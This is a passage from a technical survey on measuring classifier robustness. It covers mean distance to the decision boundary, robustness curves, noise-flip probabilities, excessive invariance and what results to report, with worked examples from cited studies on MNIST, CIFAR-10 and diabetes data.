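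The harm from fitting wrong labels also depends on the shape of the boundary away from the data. In another of Paleka and Sanyal's examples, all the data lie along a line in a plane. A classifier can fit a wrong label with a tiny interval on the line, which endangers only the points right beside it. It can also use a T-shaped region that is narrow where it touches the line and wide above it. Every point under the top of the T is a short upward move from the wrong class, although hardly any data lie inside the region. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that neural networks tend to behave more like the T, because their boundaries are smoother away from the data. They also cite experiments in which adversarially trained models did not memorise wrong labels, which may be one way adversarial training increases distances to the boundary.

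Mislabelled points can also shift the existing boundary. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen (2022) found that classifiers often stay accurate when label errors are spread evenly over the data, but lose accuracy even at low error rates if the errors are concentrated where the boundary can move. Oyen measured accuracy, so the effect on distance to the boundary is unknown.

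*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) reports experiments in which flipping enough training labels made a classifier more robust, reducing its error rate under attack. When few labels were flipped, the classifier could still fit all the training data, and training led to the solution with the widest margin on those data. When more were flipped, no solution fit all the training data, so training led to a different classifier, which did better on new data under attack. The paper does not recommend adding wrong labels to make classifiers robust.

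## Tests of the average distance as a measure

Comparisons of model families usually treat a larger mean boundary distance as a sign of greater robustness. Several studies have examined this assumption. The mean depends on which points are included, doesn't show how the distances are spread, and describes worst-case changes rather than ordinary noise. A boundary can also be so far from a point that the classifier keeps the same label after the true class has changed.

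### Easy and hard points

A point near the edge of its class is close to the decision boundary even under a perfect classifier, so a sample with many such points has a low mean distance whatever the model. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, call the mean statistically weak for this reason. For each of two networks, LeNet5 on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they drew 100 validation images and sorted them by the network's loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The 50 images with the lowest loss had a mean distance about 2.2 times that of the other 50 for LeNet5, and about 2.6 times for ResNet18.

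Their remedy is to divide each distance by a measure of how easy the point is:

score = average of D(x) / g(x), with g(x) = −ln(e^loss − 1)

Two-class logistic regression turns a linear output f(x) into a probability, and g(x) then equals |f(x)| at every correctly classified point. Since D(x) is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, the ratio D(x)/g(x) is 1/‖w‖ at all of these points. For the earlier classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, it is 0.2. No such rule holds for neural networks, but Giraudon and colleagues found that their distances grow roughly in line with g. With the new score, the two halves differed by a factor of only about 1.2 for LeNet5, where the hard half scored higher, and 1.3 for ResNet18.

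The remedy is seriously flawed because the new score measures how slowly the output grows with distance, which depends on the scale of the weights. The classifier 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 100 has the same boundary as the first one, but its score is 0.02. Giraudon and colleagues require that, under any good score, if two classifiers are equally accurate, the one whose boundary is farther from every correctly classified point must not score lower. The new score can break this rule.

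Giraudon and colleagues' criticism of the plain mean is fair, but comparing the easiest half of the points with the hardest half exaggerates the problem. If the distances have a standard deviation of 60% of their mean, the mean of a random sample of 100 points will be within about 12% of the true mean 95% of the time. With 1,000 points, it will be within about 4%. Testing two models on the same points usually cancels part of this error. Giraudon and colleagues measured an ordinary and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on only 60 images and got means of 2.4 and 7.1, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error.

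A bigger sample doesn't make the mean distance more representative if the data come from the wrong population. A diabetes classifier tested on confirmed patients and healthy volunteers will have a larger mean distance than the same classifier used in a clinic with many borderline cases. Hard cases can also have a large effect on the error rate. Giraudon and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 images with effects such as rain, fog and compression. A ResNet18 made no errors on the easiest images, and its error rate climbed fastest once they included the hardest fifth.

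### Slightly different test sets

In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) measured how much a robustness figure varies between test sets on which a model is about equally accurate. They used ensembles of seven trees, some trained normally and some trained to resist attacks. They measured robustness as a share of test points rather than a mean distance, counting a point as robust if the model labels it correctly and no permitted change to a single feature can flip the prediction. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the permitted change was 0.03 for the diabetes dataset, 0.07 for RNA and 0.15 for breast cancer.

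They made 100 new test sets for each model by moving every point a small random amount, and used only the sets on which accuracy stayed roughly the same. The table gives the lowest and highest results for the largest moves they tried, which were up to 0.04 per feature for the diabetes and RNA data and up to 0.08 for the breast cancer data.

| Data and training | Accuracy | Share robust |
|---|---|---|
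| Diabetes, ordinary | 68.8–72.7% | 63.0–70.1% |
| Diabetes, robust | 70.8–74.7% | 67.5–73.4% |
| RNA, ordinary | 76.8–77.5% | 65.0–68.6% |
| RNA, robust | 75.2–76.1% | 70.3–72.3% |
| Breast cancer, ordinary | 93.3–97.0% | 90.4–96.3% |
| Breast cancer, robust | 92.6–95.6% | 90.4–95.6% |

On the diabetes dataset, the ordinary ensemble's best result beats the robust ensemble's worst. The two ensembles' ranges of results do not overlap on the RNA dataset, so the evidence for an advantage from robust training is stronger there.

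These ranges probably understate the problem. The diabetes test set has about 154 patients, so the ordinary ensemble's range is 97 to 108 robust patients. Drawing 154 new patients would produce more variation than nudging the old ones. For a share of 65%, the usual 95% interval extends about 7.5 percentage points either side.

When points move a little, the mean distance to the boundary is steadier than the share of points beyond a threshold distance. Moving a point by ε changes its distance to the boundary by at most ε, and random moves tend to cancel in the average. The share can jump, because a small move can take a point across the threshold and change whether it is counted.

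Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure, resilience, which counts a point only if its prediction and those of all its close neighbours withstand the attack. Resilience can reverse a ranking based on the robust share. On the breast cancer data, a single robustly trained tree of depth five had a robust share of 94.1%, against 91.1% for an ordinary tree. When neighbours up to 0.05 away were included, the robustly trained tree scored 79.3% and the ordinary tree 87.4%. The robustly trained tree apparently had many points only just outside the range of the attack.

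If an attack can move every feature by up to δ, requiring neighbours within ε to be safe as well is the same as testing the original point against an attack of size δ + ε. For such an attack, resilience adds a second attack size, and a natural next step is to look at all sizes. The equivalence is not exact in these experiments, where the attack could change only one feature.

### Robustness curves

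A robustness curve gives, for each ε, the share of points that the classifier already mislabels or would mislabel after some change of size up to ε. The curve starts at the ordinary error rate and rises as ε grows. As with the margin curve, the area above it is a mean boundary distance, but here misclassified points count as zero.

Two curves with the same area above them can have very different shapes. Suppose two classifiers make no errors and both have a mean distance of 1. The first has every point at distance 1, while the second has a fifth of its points at 0.05 and the rest at about 1.24. The first curve stays at zero until ε reaches 1, but the second jumps to 20% at 0.05. CERTIFAI attributes the diabetes tree's low score to many points lying near its boundaries, which is a claim about the left-hand end of the curve.

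Curves can also cross any number of times. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* proves that for any two finite lists of change sizes with no size in common, some dataset has two error-free classifiers, one of which does better at every size on the first list and the other at every size on the second. A single feature is enough. In a seven-point example, one class has points at −11, −13 and −13, and the other has points at 12, 12, 14 and 14. One classifier has its boundary at −10 and the other at 10. The table counts the points that a change of size ε can flip.

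| ε | Cut at −10 | Cut at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |

Which cut does better changes at every step, because each cut is close to a different class and the construction can space the two classes independently. The mean distances, 14.1 and 11.3, depend mostly on points more than 20 away, which do not affect any row of the table.

Real networks cross too. The same paper compares five small CIFAR-10 networks under L∞ attacks, which may miss some flips.

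| Training | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin-widening and adversarial | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin-widening for L1 and L∞ | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255 and the highest of the four robust methods at 8/255, a change in ranking that a mean would not show. With linear interpolation between the figures, the area above the error curve from 1/255 to 8/255 is about 2.9 for the robust-loss network and 2.2 for the adversarially trained one (in units of 1/255). The robust-loss network would therefore probably have the higher mean distance, although it makes more errors under the smallest changes.

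A curve can also show that a model has adapted to the threshold used to test it. Networks trained to withstand L∞ changes of 0.1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have curves whose slope changes at about 0.1. The paper suggests that training may have pushed the boundary only just past the threshold for many points. The error at 0.1 alone would not reveal this. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single threshold, and only five examined thresholds extensively.

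A robustness curve still depends on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues, who introduced these curves, give an example in which the boundary is a parabola and every point is at an L2 distance of 1 from it. The L2 curve jumps from 0 to 1, but the L1 and L∞ curves climb in several steps because the points are not all equally far from the boundary under those norms. Even two linear classifiers can have curves that cross under L2 but not under L∞.

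### Ordinary noise

Boundary distance describes the worst case, but someone worried about a faulty thermometer or a typing error wants to know how often an ordinary change flips the prediction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that distances to counterfactuals, such as CERTIFAI's score, cannot measure this. They propose measuring the probability that a prediction stays the same under a stated noise distribution, which can differ between inputs.

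The two measures disagree partly because of the shape of the boundary. Suppose a tree predicts B if both features are above 0 and A otherwise, and we add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. All three points in the table are at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary.

| Point | Prediction | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | B | 16% |
| (1, 1) | B | 29% |
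| (−0.71, −0.71) | A | 6% |

Noise can push (1, 1) across either of two edges, while (1, 5) is likely to cross only one. The third point lies outside the corner and flips only if both features rise enough. The effect grows with the number of features. If the B region had ten such edges, each at distance 1 from the point, the chance of a flip would be 82%. A deep leaf in a tree can have that many edges, so a tree and a smooth model with the same mean distance may have very different flip rates under noise.

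The direction of the noise matters as well, even for a linear classifier. Suppose a point lies at distance 1 from a vertical boundary. If the horizontal noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the vertical noise 0.5, the prediction flips 31% of the time. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it flips 2% of the time.

Scher and Trügler compared a test point's distance to the decision boundary with the chance that noise flips its predicted class. They used a random forest on a two-class version of Iris and a neural network on the ionosphere data, drawing 10,000 noisy copies of each test point. The two measures ranked the points partly differently. Many points had almost no chance of a flip, so extra distance made no practical difference for them, though it would still raise the average distance.

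They also trained a network to predict whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be above or below 10 km. The weather data came with ten alternative versions of every hour's values, so they could estimate the noise for each prediction separately. Most predictions were almost certain to stay the same, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. Distance alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't measure the size of the errors in the weather data.

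Their caution that sampling works only with a small number of features seems too pessimistic, since the standard error of a sampled probability does not depend on the number of features. With 10,000 samples, it is at most half a percentage point. Describing the noise realistically and estimating very rare flips are harder problems. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) derives formulas that estimate the same kind of probability more efficiently than sampling.

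The best defence of the mean is that Scher and Trügler ranked individual predictions, not models. Differences between points may average out, and for linear classifiers there is a theorem to this effect. Fawzi and colleagues define a point's noise distance as the greatest length at which a change in a random direction flips the prediction with a probability of at most α. For α below 1/12 and d features, they prove that

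c₁√d × mean of D ≤ mean noise distance ≤ c₂√d × mean of D

where c₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/α)) and c₂ = 1/√(1 − 12α). With α at 1%, these constants are 0.31 and 1.07.

The factor √d appears because a random change spreads over all d directions and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. A random change of length η moves the point towards or away from the boundary by an amount with a standard deviation of η/√d. For large d this amount is nearly Gaussian, so the chance of a flip is 1% when D is about 2.33 × η/√d, which means η is about 0.43√d × D.

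The measured ratios of mean noise distance to mean boundary distance are close to the predicted ones. For images of digits, which have 784 pixels, the predicted ratio is 12. Fawzi and colleagues' linear support vector machine had a mean noise distance of 0.97 and a mean boundary distance of 0.08, a ratio of 12. For the photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, the predicted ratio is 24, and the distances were 0.94 and 0.04. Support vector machines with polynomial kernels had similar ratios, although the theorem does not cover them. On the digits, the linear, degree-2 and degree-3 models ranked in the same order by both measures.

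The mean can therefore rank linear classifiers correctly for noise that is equally strong in every direction. Its ranking is less predictable for other models. Fawzi and colleagues gave no noise distances for their RBF models, because these models often assign one class to small pockets and the other class to the rest of the space. A point outside the pockets may be only a modest distance from the boundary, yet random noise of any length almost never moves it into a pocket.

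### A boundary that is too far away

A larger distance is better only up to a point. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters the true class of x. If the boundary is farther from x than ε*(x), the classifier gives the changed input its old label, which is now wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such inputs invariance adversarial examples. The classifier is too insensitive to the change, but the mean distance counts this error as extra robustness.

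Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's internal activations. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), gives a simple example. A digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white is very robust under L∞, because rounding removes most small changes. But rounding can also make a picture that people read as a 4 identical to a 1, so the classifier can't tell them apart.

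Tramèr and colleagues tested how often this happens when changes are no larger than those robust MNIST models withstand. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the test image to look more like it. They also made some alterations by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% of a human panel agreed on a new label.

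| Permitted change | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model in the study was proven to label 87% of test digits correctly under every L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the altered digits within that limit, it agreed with people 60% of the time when the alterations were automatic and 12% when they were made by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even when the alteration had changed which digit the picture showed. Across the models, the more robust ones tended to disagree with people more often.

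Under any simple norm, changes of the same size can either alter an image's class or preserve it. An L2 change of 19 can replace the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while a random change of the same size leaves a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

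This matters more for models that are more robust. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models withstood large changes, and they accept that the conflict is not yet visible on harder tasks. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured had a mean L2 distance of at most 0.19. A change of that size is far too small to turn one object into another, so a larger distance is still an improvement for models like this one.

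A modest average distance does not rule out excessive invariance, where the prediction stays the same even though the true class changes, because each distance is measured only to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, but left ten of the dimensions out of its input. It was almost 100% accurate on test data, yet changing only those ten coordinates can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

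### The distance between classes as a yardstick

Since ε*(x) is usually unknown, researchers need a substitute. One is the average distance from a training point to the nearest training point of the other class, which Fawzi and colleagues used as a reference length. It was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. If a classifier labels all the training points correctly, its mean boundary distance over them cannot exceed this length, because each of those nearest points is a counterfactual.

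For many points, the actual maximum distance to the boundary is lower. When two points of different classes are each other's nearest points from another class, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the distance between them and average at most half of it. The best support vector machine on the digits reached 44% of the yardstick, so it had less room for improvement than that percentage suggests.

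The smallest gap in a data set limits which thresholds make sense. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* lists these gaps for samples of several data sets, with features scaled from 0 to 1. Under L∞, the smallest is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for traffic signs. By the same halving argument, no classifier can be correct and robust at every traffic sign for changes larger than 0.035 (about 9 of the 255 brightness levels), so a threshold of 0.3 would be pointless for that data set.

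But the distance to the nearest example of another class can greatly overstate how large a change a classifier should withstand. The paper describes robustness to changes of 0.3 as reasonable for MNIST, based on the gap of 0.88. Tramèr and colleagues found that a change of 0.3 can alter the label people give to a digit, and that changes of 0.4 did so for 88% of the digits they altered by hand. The nearest example in a finite data set is often much farther away than the nearest possible member of the other class. Adding data can only shorten the distance to the nearest example, so the measure also depends on the sample.

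### What to report

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* recommends robustness curves as the standard way to compare models, with thresholds chosen to suit the data. Curves alone don't show how someone obtained the distances. The table gives an invented example of a fuller report, for a decision tree and a neural network tested on 154 diabetes patients.

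| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | L1, with L2 and L∞ results alongside |
| Scaling | each feature divided by its median absolute deviation in the training data; no negative readings allowed |
| Search method | exact for the tree; for the network, the nearest flip from three searches, plus a proven lower bound where one is available |
| Treatment of errors | misclassified patients count as zero; accuracy and the plain mean given separately |
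| Sample | the same 154 test patients for both models; how the clinic selected them; a 95% interval for the difference in means |
| Distribution | both robustness curves, the median, and the share of patients within a small distance chosen in advance |

The interval should be calculated from the differences between the two models' distances for each patient, because the models share easy and hard cases. Publishing the individual distances would be even better, since readers could draw the curves, treat errors differently or leave out a few extreme points. If the report presents the score as protection against measurement error, it also needs to estimate that error and the chance that it flips a prediction.
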